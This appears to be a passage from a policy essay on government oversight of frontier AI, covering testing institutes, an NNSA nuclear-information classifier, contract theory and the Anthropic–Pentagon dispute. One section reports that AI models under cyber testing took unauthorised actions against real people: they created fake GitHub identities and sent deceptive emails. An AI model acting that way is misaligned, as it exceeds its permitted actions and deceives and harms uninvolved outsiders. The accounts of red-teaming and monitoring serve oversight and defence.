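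A White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is adding a third channel. Its charter, adopted on 15 October, gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. Emil Michael, a vice chair of the task force and the Pentagon official who wrote the memorandum against Anthropic, will build a system for developers to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). In December, six developers agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. These pledges are also voluntary (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

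### Testing in Britain

Britain's AI Security Institute tests the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities and the risk of misuse. Like its American counterpart, it relies on developers for access and cannot block a release.

The institute's access also depends on the US government. The Trump administration had asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute before release. It has dropped that request, according to a Telegraph report summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Britain could lose early access again if the administration changed its mind, even if the institute and the developers wanted to continue.

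The institute has published at least one result that was unfavourable to the developers. During cybersecurity tests in July, two models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. Nolan notes that the 19 actions came from a few connected behaviours rather than 19 separate incidents.

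The institute had given the models internet access and switched off key cyber safeguards, so the result is a poor guide to their behaviour with ordinary customers. It may be more relevant to a military that wants a cyber model with few refusals and a live network connection. The tests also harmed outsiders who had not agreed to take part. The institute is now building network controls and real-time monitoring to catch such behaviour sooner.

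### The nuclear classifier

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) is the part of the Energy Department that maintains American nuclear weapons. In April 2024 it began testing whether Claude 3 Sonnet would give away dangerous nuclear information. Its experts red-teamed the model, meaning they tried to break its safeguards. They worked in a top secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for such an advanced model, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). They later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

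After a year of red-teaming, the NNSA wrote a list of indicators that help distinguish a student asking how a reactor works from someone trying to build a bomb, though both may use many of the same words, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). Anthropic, the NNSA and the Energy Department's national laboratories used the list to develop a classifier that labels nuclear conversations as benign or concerning.

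They wrote more than 300 synthetic prompts and tested the classifier on those, to avoid exposing real users' conversations. The NNSA checked the classifier's labels and helped refine it, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The classifier was right 96% of the time in preliminary testing.

With 300 prompts, 96% means 288 correct labels and 12 mistakes. The accuracy figure alone does not show which kind of mistake they were. Suppose half the prompts were dangerous and half harmless:

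- If all 12 mistakes were dangerous prompts that the classifier missed, it caught 92% of the dangerous ones and raised no false alarms.
- If all 12 were false alarms, it caught every dangerous prompt but flagged 8% of the harmless ones. Among 10,000 harmless conversations, it would flag 800.

The second classifier would be much harder to use, because dangerous conversations are presumably rare. If there were five among those 10,000, reviewers would have to read about 805 conversations to find them. A test of 300 prompts is also fairly small, so even on new prompts of the same kind, the true accuracy could be from about 93% to 98%. If the developers adjusted the classifier using the same prompts they measured it on, the 96% would somewhat overstate its accuracy.

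Anthropic has deployed the classifier on some of Claude's traffic and says early data suggest that it works well on real conversations. That claim is encouraging but vaguer than the test result. The company also planned to share its approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

The project worked partly because the NNSA knew which questions should cause alarm, Anthropic could run a classifier on its own service and act on the results, and both wanted to keep ordinary users from learning how to build a bomb. But when the Pentagon uses a model on a classified network, the government is the user, and it may not want the developer to flag anything. The classifier is therefore good evidence that the two sides can build a safeguard against other people, but weak evidence that they could build one against misuse by the government.

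### The meeting of 4 December 2025

At this meeting, Anthropic reportedly offered exceptions that would have settled hard cases one at a time. Michael said the Department "would have to call Anthropic in real time" to get an exception to a red line.

Michael gave this account more than three months later, during the lawsuit. The district court called the proposal an "offer to permit an exception", which sounds more generous than Michael's phrase "would have to". The court's order does not quote anyone from Anthropic on what the company's leaders said that day.

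Anthropic denies the broader accusation that it wanted a veto over military operations. Its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) calls that theory "factually unsupported", citing the company's lack of access to deployed models. The brief also says Anthropic has never tried to use its policy to exert "authority, control, or command" over customers. In a public statement on 26 February, Amodei said the company had never objected to particular operations or tried to limit the use of its technology "in an ad hoc manner".

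The two sides' descriptions can both be sincere, because they start from different defaults. Suppose several fast boats approach a warship at night, and the captain wants Claude to choose which ones to fire on because the crew can't keep up. Anthropic starts from a policy that forbids this, so the telephone call might get the captain permission that would otherwise be unavailable. The Department starts from the position that it may do anything lawful, so the captain already has permission, and the call adds a delay and a civilian who could refuse.

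Anthropic has a veto if the captain must wait when nobody answers the call. If the captain may go ahead and explain afterwards, the call is consultation. On Michael's account, the Department needed authorisation, so Anthropic had a veto over exceptions, though only for uses that the policy already banned.

Anthropic's point about access is correct but does not fully answer Michael. The Department expects its officers to keep its agreements, so a conscientious captain would wait for the call even though the software did not require it.

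The proposal also fits poorly with Anthropic's argument that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, since urgency would not make Claude more reliable. A call would make more sense for borderline cases, such as whether a system with some human supervision counts as autonomous. The parties could settle many of those in advance by working through cases like that of the boats during an exercise and writing down the answers.

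### Secrecy

Much about all these arrangements is not public. The White House has not published its August framework. Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for documents about it and reached an agreement with the government in September. The Office of the National Cyber Director then declined to produce key ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Nolan reported that Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants stronger federal rules, complained that "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work".

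Some secrecy is reasonable. Publishing the test questions would help a developer train its model to pass, and details of how a nuclear safeguard was tested could help someone evade it. But the government could publish who takes part, how many models they have tested, what powers they have and how often they find serious problems. The nuclear project disclosed its method, the approximate number of prompts and the accuracy, even though it drew on some of the government's most sensitive knowledge. There is no obvious reason to keep the rules for reviewing commercial models more secret than that.

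### Capture

An overseer can also come to serve the interests of those it oversees, which political scientists call capture. The American centre is vulnerable because it is small and depends on developers' cooperation. Its budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's and one-twentieth of the maximum value of Anthropic's two-year Pentagon agreement. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics quoted by ABC News fear that the administration could alter or mute findings to please the industry.

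Others replied that closer ties to the White House could bring the centre more prominence and money. A larger budget would let it hire people who can challenge a developer's claims, but the centre would gain little independence if officials could still suppress its results. OpenAI has also asked for more funding for the centre. That request invites suspicion because the centre examines OpenAI, although a weak examiner would serve the company's interests better than a strong one.

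Capture can also work in the other direction. OpenAI's engineers at the Pentagon are there to make the system useful, and they will probably come to share their military colleagues' priorities. That may make them better at noticing practical faults but more reluctant to object to a mission. Safety researchers who report separately to OpenAI would help, provided their careers do not depend on pleasing the customer.

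The government can also pressure a whole company. The Pentagon's Emil Michael has vowed to use export controls and other executive powers against developers that do not cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. A developer under such a threat may hand over more information, but it has less freedom to refuse a request it thinks is wrong.

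### Unclear authority

Several American bodies now help review new models, and it is unclear which would prevail in a disagreement. A presidential order in June authorised the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models the August framework covers. Officials from across the administration conduct the reviews, the Commerce Department's centre runs its own tests, and the task force sets deadlines. If one group thought a model was too dangerous to release and another did not, the developer could presumably release it, because the whole process is voluntary.

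The task force has begun to divide up the work. Besides Michael's reporting system, it has a working group on the companies' pledges, which the director of national intelligence and the national cyber director will run. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the proposed FRONTIER Act, wants to give the job to a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned". A single agency would at least make it clear who is responsible for failures. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute fears that the current process is already becoming a "de facto licensing regime", in which a company needs approval that no law requires.

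None of these bodies has clear authority over a model in military service. The working group might have been a natural place to raise concerns about such a model, but as far as is publicly known, it has no power to act on them.

### Delay

Consultation takes time, and the captain facing the boats has very little. Reviewing a model before deployment avoids this problem because nobody is waiting for an answer during a fight. The 30-day limit in the August framework is also short compared with the months that security approval can take.

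Building a relationship between a developer and the government takes longer than settling a single case by telephone. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance. The nuclear project took about 16 months to go from the first tests to a working classifier, and Anthropic released new models in the meantime. But the classifier is a separate program, so Anthropic can in principle keep using it with new models after fresh testing, and this kind of work can remain useful for years.

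### Dependence on particular people

Joint oversight relies on people who know and trust each other, and those relationships have to be rebuilt when people leave. In April, the administration hired a director for the American testing centre and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also acting director. Developers still have their agreements with the centre, but they have to keep explaining themselves to new people.

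Trust can also disappear without any change in staff. The NNSA had worked with Anthropic for almost two years when it issued stop-work orders to the company in March because of a dispute unrelated to nuclear safeguards.

Michael held it against Anthropic when one of its executives asked about a military operation, and he is now building the system through which developers must report their own failures. The task force has warned that it will not tolerate "delayed notification", which gives developers a reason to report promptly, but Michael's reaction to the question also gives them a reason to disclose as little as they can.

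In American aviation, pilots can report their mistakes to NASA, which removes their names, and the aviation regulator generally does not use the reports to punish them. The government could offer AI developers similar protection by having a separate body collect their reports and by promising not to exclude a supplier because of an honest report. Anonymity would be harder to protect because there are so few developers that officials could often guess which model was involved. Developers would therefore rely more on the promise than on anonymity, and they would want it in writing.

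## Do written rules and cooperation replace or support each other?

A developer that wants a written promise of cooperation is relying on both a contract and joint oversight, and scholars have long argued about how well the two work together. A detailed contract can signal distrust and encourage each side to do only what the text requires, but it can also make people secure enough to share information they would otherwise withhold. Most studies of companies support the more hopeful view. However, the theory also identifies conditions under which cooperation breaks down, and several of them are common in military AI.

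### Who decides what the contract leaves open

Contracts have gaps because people cannot foresee or prove everything. Hart and Moore (1988), in *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation*, pointed out that the parties may be unable to describe future circumstances in enough detail for a court to verify later which ones occurred. A clause that requires an agency to re-test a model whenever its work "changes significantly" has this weakness, because both sides might know that the work had changed but be unable to prove it to a judge.

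When a contract doesn't cover a situation, somebody still has to decide what happens. Hart (2017), in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, calls this power a residual control right and argues that owning an asset means having that right. In his example, a company opens a power plant beside a coal mine and signs a long contract for coal. Ten years later, the coal's ash content turns out to matter, but the contract doesn't cover it. The mine's owner can supply high-ash coal and charge a lot for anything better, because bringing coal from elsewhere would be expensive for the company. Economists call this hold-up. A company that expects it may choose a site between several mines, despite the extra transport costs. It could also buy the mine, but the mine's manager would then need permission to try new ideas and would have less reason to think of any.

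An agency that builds its work around one model depends on that model's developer, much as a plant built beside a single mine depends on that mine. Buying from several developers is like building the plant between several mines. Hart adds that buying the mine would achieve little if its manager were indispensable. A government that took over a model without the engineers who can retrain it would have much the same problem.

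The residual control right, which is the right to decide whatever a contract leaves open, often belongs to whoever runs the AI software. The Department runs Claude Gov, so it holds this right there, while OpenAI keeps part of the right by running its own safeguards.

Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole criticized the theory of incomplete contracts, arguing that parties who can predict what each outcome would be worth to them can write a good contract without describing the outcomes in advance. Hart and Moore (1998) replied in *Foundations of incomplete contracts* with a model meant to give the theory a rigorous basis. The criticism applies less to contracts for language models, since neither side can predict what next year's version will be able to do or what that will be worth.

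### Promises that no court enforces

Companies fill many of these gaps informally. The classic study is Macaulay's *Non-Contractual Relations in Business* (1963). According to Jennejohn's *Braided Agreements and New Frontiers for Relational Contract Theory* (2020), it presented evidence that businesses get their flexibility from informal norms and not from legal doctrine. The legal scholar Ian Macneil later wrote about "relational" contracts, and economists adopted the word. *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 2001) defines them as informal agreements sustained by the value of future relationships.

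Relational contracts can cover things that both parties can see but neither can prove. But no outsider will enforce them, so they work only if each side would lose more than it gained by breaking its word.

Suppose an agency has promised to consult a developer before putting a model to any new use. Breaking the promise would bring the agency a one-time gain, *G*. The developer would then stop cooperating for good and do only what the contract requires. Let *V* be how much more the agency gets in each period from cooperation than from its best alternative, and let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight it gives to the next period compared with this one. By breaking its promise, the agency loses δ*V* next period, δ²*V* in the one after, and so on, which adds up to δ/(1−δ) times *V*. It therefore has reason to keep its promise only if:

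*G* ≤ δ/(1−δ) × *V*

Baker and colleagues use an interest rate, *r*, and multiply the value of the relationship by 1/*r*. The two versions are the same when δ = 1/(1+*r*).

With δ at 0.8, the multiplier is 4. If cooperation gives the agency 15 a year and its best alternative gives it 5, *V* is 10 and the future relationship is worth 40, which outweighs a temptation of 30. If a rival supplier then raises the value of the alternative from 5 to 9, *V* falls to 6 and the future relationship is worth 24. Cooperation fails because the agency has less to lose, even though the developer's service is as good as before and the officials are no less honest.

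The weight on the future, δ, also reflects the chance that the relationship will continue. If officials expect to leave soon, or think the next administration will choose another supplier, δ might drop to 0.7. A *V* of 10 would then support cooperation only against temptations up to about 23. A known end date is worse. In the simplest models, nobody has a reason to cooperate in the last period, so nobody has one in the period before it, and so on back to the first.

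The calculation also assumes that the developer notices the broken promise. If it has only an even chance of finding out, the agency's expected loss falls from 40 to 20, which is less than the 30 it gains by breaking the promise. The chance of discovery would have to be at least 75% for the promise to hold, and a developer that cannot see prompts has a far lower chance than that. A contractual right to see usage records would make unwritten promises more credible, which is the best reason to think that written rules can support cooperation in military AI.

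### When a better contract does harm

Improving a contract's written terms does not always help. *From Incentives to Control to Adaptation* (Gibbons, Baker and Murphy, 2022) looks back on two decades of work that began with Lincoln Electric, which paid workers a fixed rate for each piece plus a discretionary bonus for qualities such as dependability and cooperation. A court could enforce the piece rate, but the bonus depended on trust.

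They found that a mediocre formal contract can make all informal cooperation impossible, even cooperation that would have worked much better than the contract, because the parties fall back on the contract if trust fails. In the earlier example, the agency gets 15 from cooperation and 5 without it. If its lawyers draft terms that would be worth 9 on their own but add nothing while the two sides are cooperating, *V* again falls to 6. The temptation of 30 is then too large for cooperation to last, and the agency ends up with 9 a year instead of 15.

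The opposite happens when the contract is so poor that the parties would rather walk away than depend on it. Better terms then make cooperation more valuable without improving the fallback. Suppose walking away is worth 5 to the agency and cooperation under crude terms is worth 11. The difference, *V*, is 6, which is too little for the promise to hold. If better drafting raises the value of cooperation to 15, *V* becomes 10 and the promise holds.

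An "any lawful use" clause probably weakens cooperation. It gives the government nearly everything it wants even if all consultation stops, so officials lose little by ending the consultation. A clause giving both sides access to test results is more likely to support cooperation, because the results are most useful to people who are still working together.

Baker and colleagues also cite the economist Benjamin Klein's warning that a shock may lead one company to abandon an informal understanding by enforcing the written contract. An agency could do this in a crisis by pointing to the words "all lawful purposes", whatever its staff had earlier agreed with the developer's engineers.

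### Contracts that prescribe joint work

Companies that develop new technology together often can't specify the product in advance. *Contracting for Innovation* (Gilson, Sabel and Scott, 2009) argues that these companies instead write contracts that specify how they will work together, then settle the details of the product as they learn more.

Their clearest example is a five-year agreement from 2001 between Deere, which makes farm machinery, and Stanadyne, which makes engine parts. Both companies knew that new parts would replace many of the existing ones, but not what the new parts would be. Stanadyne did not have to make anything, and Deere did not have to buy anything, until Deere placed an order. But the agreement committed Stanadyne to a Deere programme that scores suppliers twice a year on quality, delivery, technical support, cost management and "wavelength", a measure of how well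 they work with Deere. The evaluation teams came from different parts of Deere, which protected Stanadyne against one manager's bias.

If managers disagreed, more senior executives from both companies had to try to settle the dispute. If they failed, it went to arbitrators. An AI agreement could easily copy the escalation to executives. Arbitration would be harder to copy, because the government would have to let outsiders rule on its conduct and, in many cases, see classified material.

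Gilson and colleagues think such arrangements last because each side invests in learning how the other works. If they parted, Deere would have to start again with a new supplier, and Stanadyne would lose what it had spent teaching Deere about its abilities. In the earlier example, this kind of learning makes the rival less attractive, because a new supplier that will eventually be worth 9 a year may be worth much less while its staff learn the agency's work.

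*Braiding* (Gilson, Sabel and Scott, 2010) discusses experiments on whether formal contracts crowd out informal ones. It criticizes this research for concentrating on contracts that reward or punish particular actions and for assuming that trust must exist beforehand. A contract that requires two companies to exchange information can help create trust, because each learns whether the other is reliable.

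They developed the theory from only three contracts and stress that they do not know how widely it applies. It also fits some military AI problems better than others. A programme like Deere's, in which the customer evaluates its supplier, would help an agency improve a model's translations. But a developer worried about surveillance needs to evaluate its customer, so such a programme would restrain the agency only if the developer could also score the agency's conduct. No published agreement provides for that.

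### Joint drafting at the Pentagon

Jennejohn tested the theory on defence procurement. Normally, the government writes a statement of work and asks suppliers for proposals, and each side prepares its documents alone. In the late twentieth century, the Pentagon began to use another method, alpha contracting, for some weapons. The government approaches one supplier, and a joint team writes the statement of work, the request for proposals and the proposal. The same people then negotiate the contract. Joint committees oversee the process, and major disputes go to a management committee that can also see what the engineers are doing.

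For contrast, Jennejohn looks at the USS Monitor, an unusually novel warship of the American Civil War, whose builders negotiated informally with the Navy's commanders and relied on personal relationships. The modern Pentagon and a supplier it has known for decades set up elaborate formal committees, even though one might expect the threat of losing future business to be enough to keep the supplier honest. Jennejohn takes this as evidence that formal structure supports trust instead of replacing it, and cites Defense Department studies which concluded that the process builds trust.

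That evidence is suggestive but thin. The Department was assessing its own method, and Jennejohn describes his study as limited in scope. Alpha contracting also usually involves a single supplier, so rivals don't threaten the value of the relationship, while the Pentagon has deliberately bought AI from several companies. The two sides were working out how to build a weapon, not how the Pentagon could use it afterwards. The method would probably work best for designing tests and safeguards, where both sides want a system that performs well.

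### What studies of companies found

The best-known survey, Poppo and Zenger's *Do Formal Contracts and Relational Governance Function as Substitutes or Complements?* (2002), covered purchases of information services, one of the closer commercial comparisons to buying AI. Managers who wrote more customised contracts also tended to report closer cooperation, and the combination was associated with better performance. Poppo and Zenger concluded that contracts and cooperation complement each other.

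A survey like this cannot easily show whether trust encourages companies to write detailed contracts or detailed contracts encourage trust. Companies may also both hire good lawyers and meet often because a deal is large and important, without either causing the other.

Much more data supports the same conclusion. *Revisiting the Interplay between Contractual and Relational Governance* (Cao and Lumineau, 2015) combined 149 studies covering 33,051 relationships between organisations. Relationships that used contracts more also tended to have more trust and stronger relational norms, the shared expectations about how partners should behave. This is evidence against the idea that contracts usually drive out trust. But most of the studies are weak evidence of cause, and combining them doesn't fix that.

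Averages also hide differences between situations. In *The effectiveness of contractual and trust-based governance in strategic alliances*, Krishnan, Geyskens and Steenkamp analysed more than 15,000 alliances from 82 samples and found that contracts worked best when uncertainty about the partner's behaviour was low to moderate and uncertainty about the wider environment was moderate to high. The environment for military AI is certainly uncertain. But on a classified network, the developer may know almost nothing about how its partner is behaving, and its uncertainty would then be above the range where contracts worked best. Giving the developer more information might bring that uncertainty within the range.

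The kind of control matters too. In the export relationships studied in *Export Relational Governance and Control Mechanisms* (2015), controlling a partner's results worked well alongside cooperation, but combining cooperation with control over how the partner did its work made both less effective. This need not contradict Gilson and colleagues, who favour contracts about process, because designing a process with a partner is different from supervising its methods. A developer that dictated every step of an analyst's work would probably get less cooperation than one that agreed with the agency on what the finished work must not contain.

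### When the customer is also the government

These studies mostly measure how well a relationship works for the organisations in it, so they leave out much of what makes a government different. An agency and a developer could trust each other, perform well and both be satisfied while monitoring people unlawfully. The data would not include the people harmed, and the condition for cooperation does not account for their losses either.

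A commercial customer that breaks its promises can lose a supplier, damage its reputation and perhaps lose a lawsuit, and it cannot rewrite the law that governs the deal. Tillipman notes that the US government can direct changes to a contract as well as end it for convenience. It can also threaten a supplier with powers that no company has. If exclusion from government work would cost a developer a lot of money, the threat of exclusion gives the developer, but not the government, a strong reason to keep its promises. A survey might still record the relationship as stable and cooperative.

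Reputation is also a weaker restraint on a government. If Deere treats one supplier badly, others will want to know why before they invest in working with it, and they can sell to other manufacturers. Developers may also hesitate to work with a government that has broken its promises, but classified military work has few other buyers, and developers will tolerate a lot of bad behaviour from a customer with a large budget.

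Governments have some advantages as partners. They seldom go bankrupt, their agencies last for decades, and legislatures, auditors and courts can examine them in ways they can't examine private companies. A well-run agency might therefore give more weight to the future than most businesses do, though its political leaders might give it less weight because they may be gone within a few years. Commercial data can't show whether the agency or its leaders will decide what to do when there is a temptation to stop cooperating.

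### Three uses of the same model

The balance between written terms and joint work should therefore depend on how the AI system is used. In a study of disputes between buyers and suppliers, *The influence of relational experience and contractual governance on the negotiation strategy*, Lumineau and Henderson (2012) distinguish contract terms that control a partner from terms that coordinate the work. The table applies a similar division to three military uses of a language model. Its terms are illustrative and do not come from any published agreement.

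| Use | Terms to fix in writing | Questions for a joint procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | Languages covered, minimum accuracy for each, who may keep the documents, notice of a new model version | New dialects and slang, recurring mistakes, when a human translator should check the result |
| Analysis of bulk personal data | Whose data is off limits, forbidden searches, what the logs record, who may read them, power to suspend access | Borderline searches, handling of people who appear in results by accident |
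| Target recommendation | Who must approve a target, maximum age of the evidence, minimum number of reviewers, no change of model during an operation | Realistic tests, what a reviewer must check, investigation of mistakes |

Translation is the easiest case. Bilingual staff can measure accuracy in each language by checking samples, and engineers and linguists can deal with problems the contract doesn't cover, such as new slang in intercepted messages. Neither side has much reason to cheat. If an agency could gain at most 5 by ignoring an informal understanding, even the weaker relationship, worth 24, would far outweigh that gain. The agency could also change suppliers easily, so the developer has good reason to fix mistakes quickly.

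Bulk personal data needs much firmer written limits. An agency may be strongly tempted to run a forbidden search, the developer may never discover it, and the people whose data is searched have no say in the arrangement. If discovery would end a relationship worth 40 to the agency, a one-in-four chance of discovery makes the expected loss only 10. A flat ban on the worst searches avoids relying on goodwill, but on a classified network it requires logs and someone outside the analyst's chain of command who has the right to read them.

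A joint procedure is still useful for borderline searches, such as looking for phones that are repeatedly near a known foreign spy's phone. Staff from both sides could discuss the search before it starts, decide how to handle data about any Americans in the results, and record the decision so that the next analyst can follow it. They should not be able to waive the ban itself, because a developer's employees may want to please an important customer and cannot consent for the people whose movements the agency wants to examine.

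Target recommendation combines high stakes with very little time. In the model used by Baker and colleagues, a promise has to withstand the largest temptation that could arise, not just the average one. If ignoring a promised safeguard would gain the agency 10 in peacetime but 60 in a war, a relationship worth 40 is enough to sustain the promise in peacetime but not in war. Years of successful peacetime exercises would therefore not show that the promise would hold in a war.

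The parties should write down the most important safeguards before an operation and build them into the software where they can, for example by putting a hold on targets whose records are out of date. Officers know how long a review takes and what a reviewer can realistically check, while the developer knows what kinds of evidence its model tends to misread. Neither could set sensible limits alone, so a process like alpha contracting, in which both sides draft the terms together, would work well here.

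The developer has no useful role while an officer is deciding whether to strike, but afterwards it can work with the agency to find out whether a mistake came from the model, the data or the person who approved the target. Although the contract cannot specify the findings in advance, it can require the agency to keep the records, give cleared engineers access to them and set a deadline for the review.

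## What did the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon show?

By the end of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon had a signed agreement and a good working relationship, and their senior people were emailing each other about the hard cases. A few months later, the government excluded Anthropic using national security powers that no commercial customer has. A federal judge in California found most of the government's actions illegal. A federal appeals court in Washington then upheld a separate exclusion under a different statute. The two rulings differ on what a supplier risks by refusing a contract term.

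### From private drafts to an ultimatum

In autumn 2025, the Department asked Anthropic to join GenAI.mil and wanted "all lawful uses" to cover its contractors and subcontractors as well as its own staff. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its two red lines. From 4 December to 4 March, Dario Amodei and Emil Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described these private talks as consistently respectful. In one email, Michael asked Anthropic to trust the Department and its "principle of all lawful use cases".

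The two sides were also arguing in public. Hegseth issued his "any lawful use" memo on 9 January, and news reports quoted him as saying that the Department would not "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars". Also in January, Amodei published an essay calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI within democracies, and he discussed the subject with the New York Times on 12 February. Michael and Amodei both mentioned the "noise" in their emails.

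Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and did not call the model unsafe or insecure. But he ended the meeting by giving Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". Otherwise, he would designate it a supply chain risk and keep it from working with the Department, the Department's partners or any other agency. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without its restrictions.

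These threats seem contradictory, because invoking the act would have implied that Anthropic was essential to national security, while the designation would imply that it was a danger. Judge Rita Lin, who decided the California case, took the contradiction as evidence that the government did not really fear sabotage.

The Department's threats to compel Anthropic to hand over its model and to exclude the company are easier to reconcile if its real objection was to Anthropic's restrictions. A military can need a model and still find the seller's restrictions intolerable. It could then either force the company to supply the model without them or stop using the model. The two threats make little sense together if the Department expected sabotage, because forcing Anthropic to hand over the model would have given the company more reason to tamper with it. Lawfare, a site that covers national security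 law, noted that the administration had apparently dropped the threat of compulsion by the day of the deadline.

### The orders and the "very close" email

In a public statement on 26 February, Amodei accepted that the Department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", but wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give it the access it wanted.

President Trump responded on social media at 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, apparently more than an hour before the deadline. He ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Department and some other agencies six months to phase it out. He also threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help during the phase-out.

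A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the Department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would have stopped a company that sells boots to the Army from using Claude to write its advertisements. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute authorised this part of the order.

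Hegseth's post also required Anthropic to keep serving the Department for up to six months. That was a strange demand to make of a company suspected of sabotage, although removing Claude overnight, just before a war, might also have been dangerous.

Michael wrote the memorandum justifying the designation on Monday 2 March, one business day after Hegseth announced the result. Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received his letter on 4 March. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about Anthropic's latest draft. "I think we are very close here," he wrote, adding that he was "running out of time". He apparently attached new contract language.

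Lin found this email hard to reconcile with a memo from two days earlier, in which Michael had called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat". She concluded that the government was negotiating privately with some optimism while publicly punishing Anthropic for its criticism. On her reading, the government would plausibly have made a quiet deal once the punishment was over.

The email also fits a simpler explanation, that the Department cared mainly about the contract term and would have been satisfied with acceptable wording. This explanation does not support the sabotage theory either, because signing a contract would not stop a saboteur. Lin's order does not quote the draft, so it is unclear how the two sides would have dealt with the red lines, though they may have been only a few words from agreement when the relationship ended.

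### The Michael memo

Michael's four-page memorandum is the only analysis behind the designation that Lin reviewed. He wrote that Anthropic had begun as a "potentially manageable technical and business negotiation" and had become a threat in stages:

- It insisted on terms that limited the Department more than the law does.
- It claimed an "approval role in the operational decision chain".
- It used the negotiations for publicity and behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".
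- During active military operations, its leadership questioned a use of Claude that its agreement with a contractor permitted.

Michael concluded that the Department would have to operate "a black box controlled by a hostile party". He also argued that the restrictive terms alone gave Anthropic "an operational veto", and that this met the legal definition of a supply chain risk.

He describes the terms accurately, since Anthropic's bans went beyond the law. The supposed approval role was the 4 December offer to consider exceptions by telephone. The complaint about the press concerns Anthropic's speech, which became central to the lawsuit. The last item refers to the Anthropic executive's comment to a software supplier.

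The government dropped Michael's most serious claim during the case. In a declaration of 17 March, he said it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. He did not repeat this in his next declaration, a week later. The government's lawyers eventually told the court that real-time access to deployed models was "not DoW's true concern". They said they were worried that Anthropic might tamper with a future version before delivering it.

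The Department also broke its own rules, which require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating with Anthropic. He said his office had taken over AI risk assessments after a reorganisation in 2025. Even so, a negotiator who is losing patience with a company is poorly placed to judge whether it is dangerous. Someone outside the talks might have asked Anthropic whether it could access a deployed model, and the answer would have removed the main argument.

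### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth used two statutes against Anthropic. Congress passed the older one, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, out of concern about attacks on military computer systems. The newer one, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The table compares them, using Lin's order for the older statute and the D.C. Circuit's opinion for the newer one.

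| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | 2010 | 2018 |
| Who may pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party may do | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Who may act | The defence secretary | The head of an agency |
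| Notice to the supplier | The statute does not require it in advance | Required in advance, unless an urgent national security interest justifies a delay |
| Where the supplier can sue | An ordinary federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days |

Under either statute, an official must find in writing that exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available".

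Two courts heard Anthropic's case because only the D.C. Circuit may review an exclusion under § 4713. In San Francisco, Anthropic challenged the § 3252 designation and Trump's and Hegseth's orders of 27 February. According to CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, § 3252 excludes Anthropic from Pentagon contracts related to military information systems, while § 4713 could lead to its exclusion from civilian agencies after an inter-agency review.

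The courts disagreed from the start. On 26 March, Lin temporarily blocked the actions challenged in her court. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit left the § 4713 exclusion in force because Anthropic had not met "the stringent requirements for a stay" (quoted in NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*). The ruling was not final, and the judges agreed that the case needed a speedy decision, according to Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026). Anthropic therefore spent the summer protected from one designation but subject to the other.

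Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao questioned at a hearing on 19 May whether a court could second-guess Hegseth. Katsas wrote the D.C. Circuit's majority opinion of 25 September, which Rao joined. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Lin had issued her final ruling on 27 August.

### Free speech

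The First Amendment forbids the government from punishing people for criticising it. Anthropic had to show Lin that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government could then defend itself by proving that it would have done the same without the speech.

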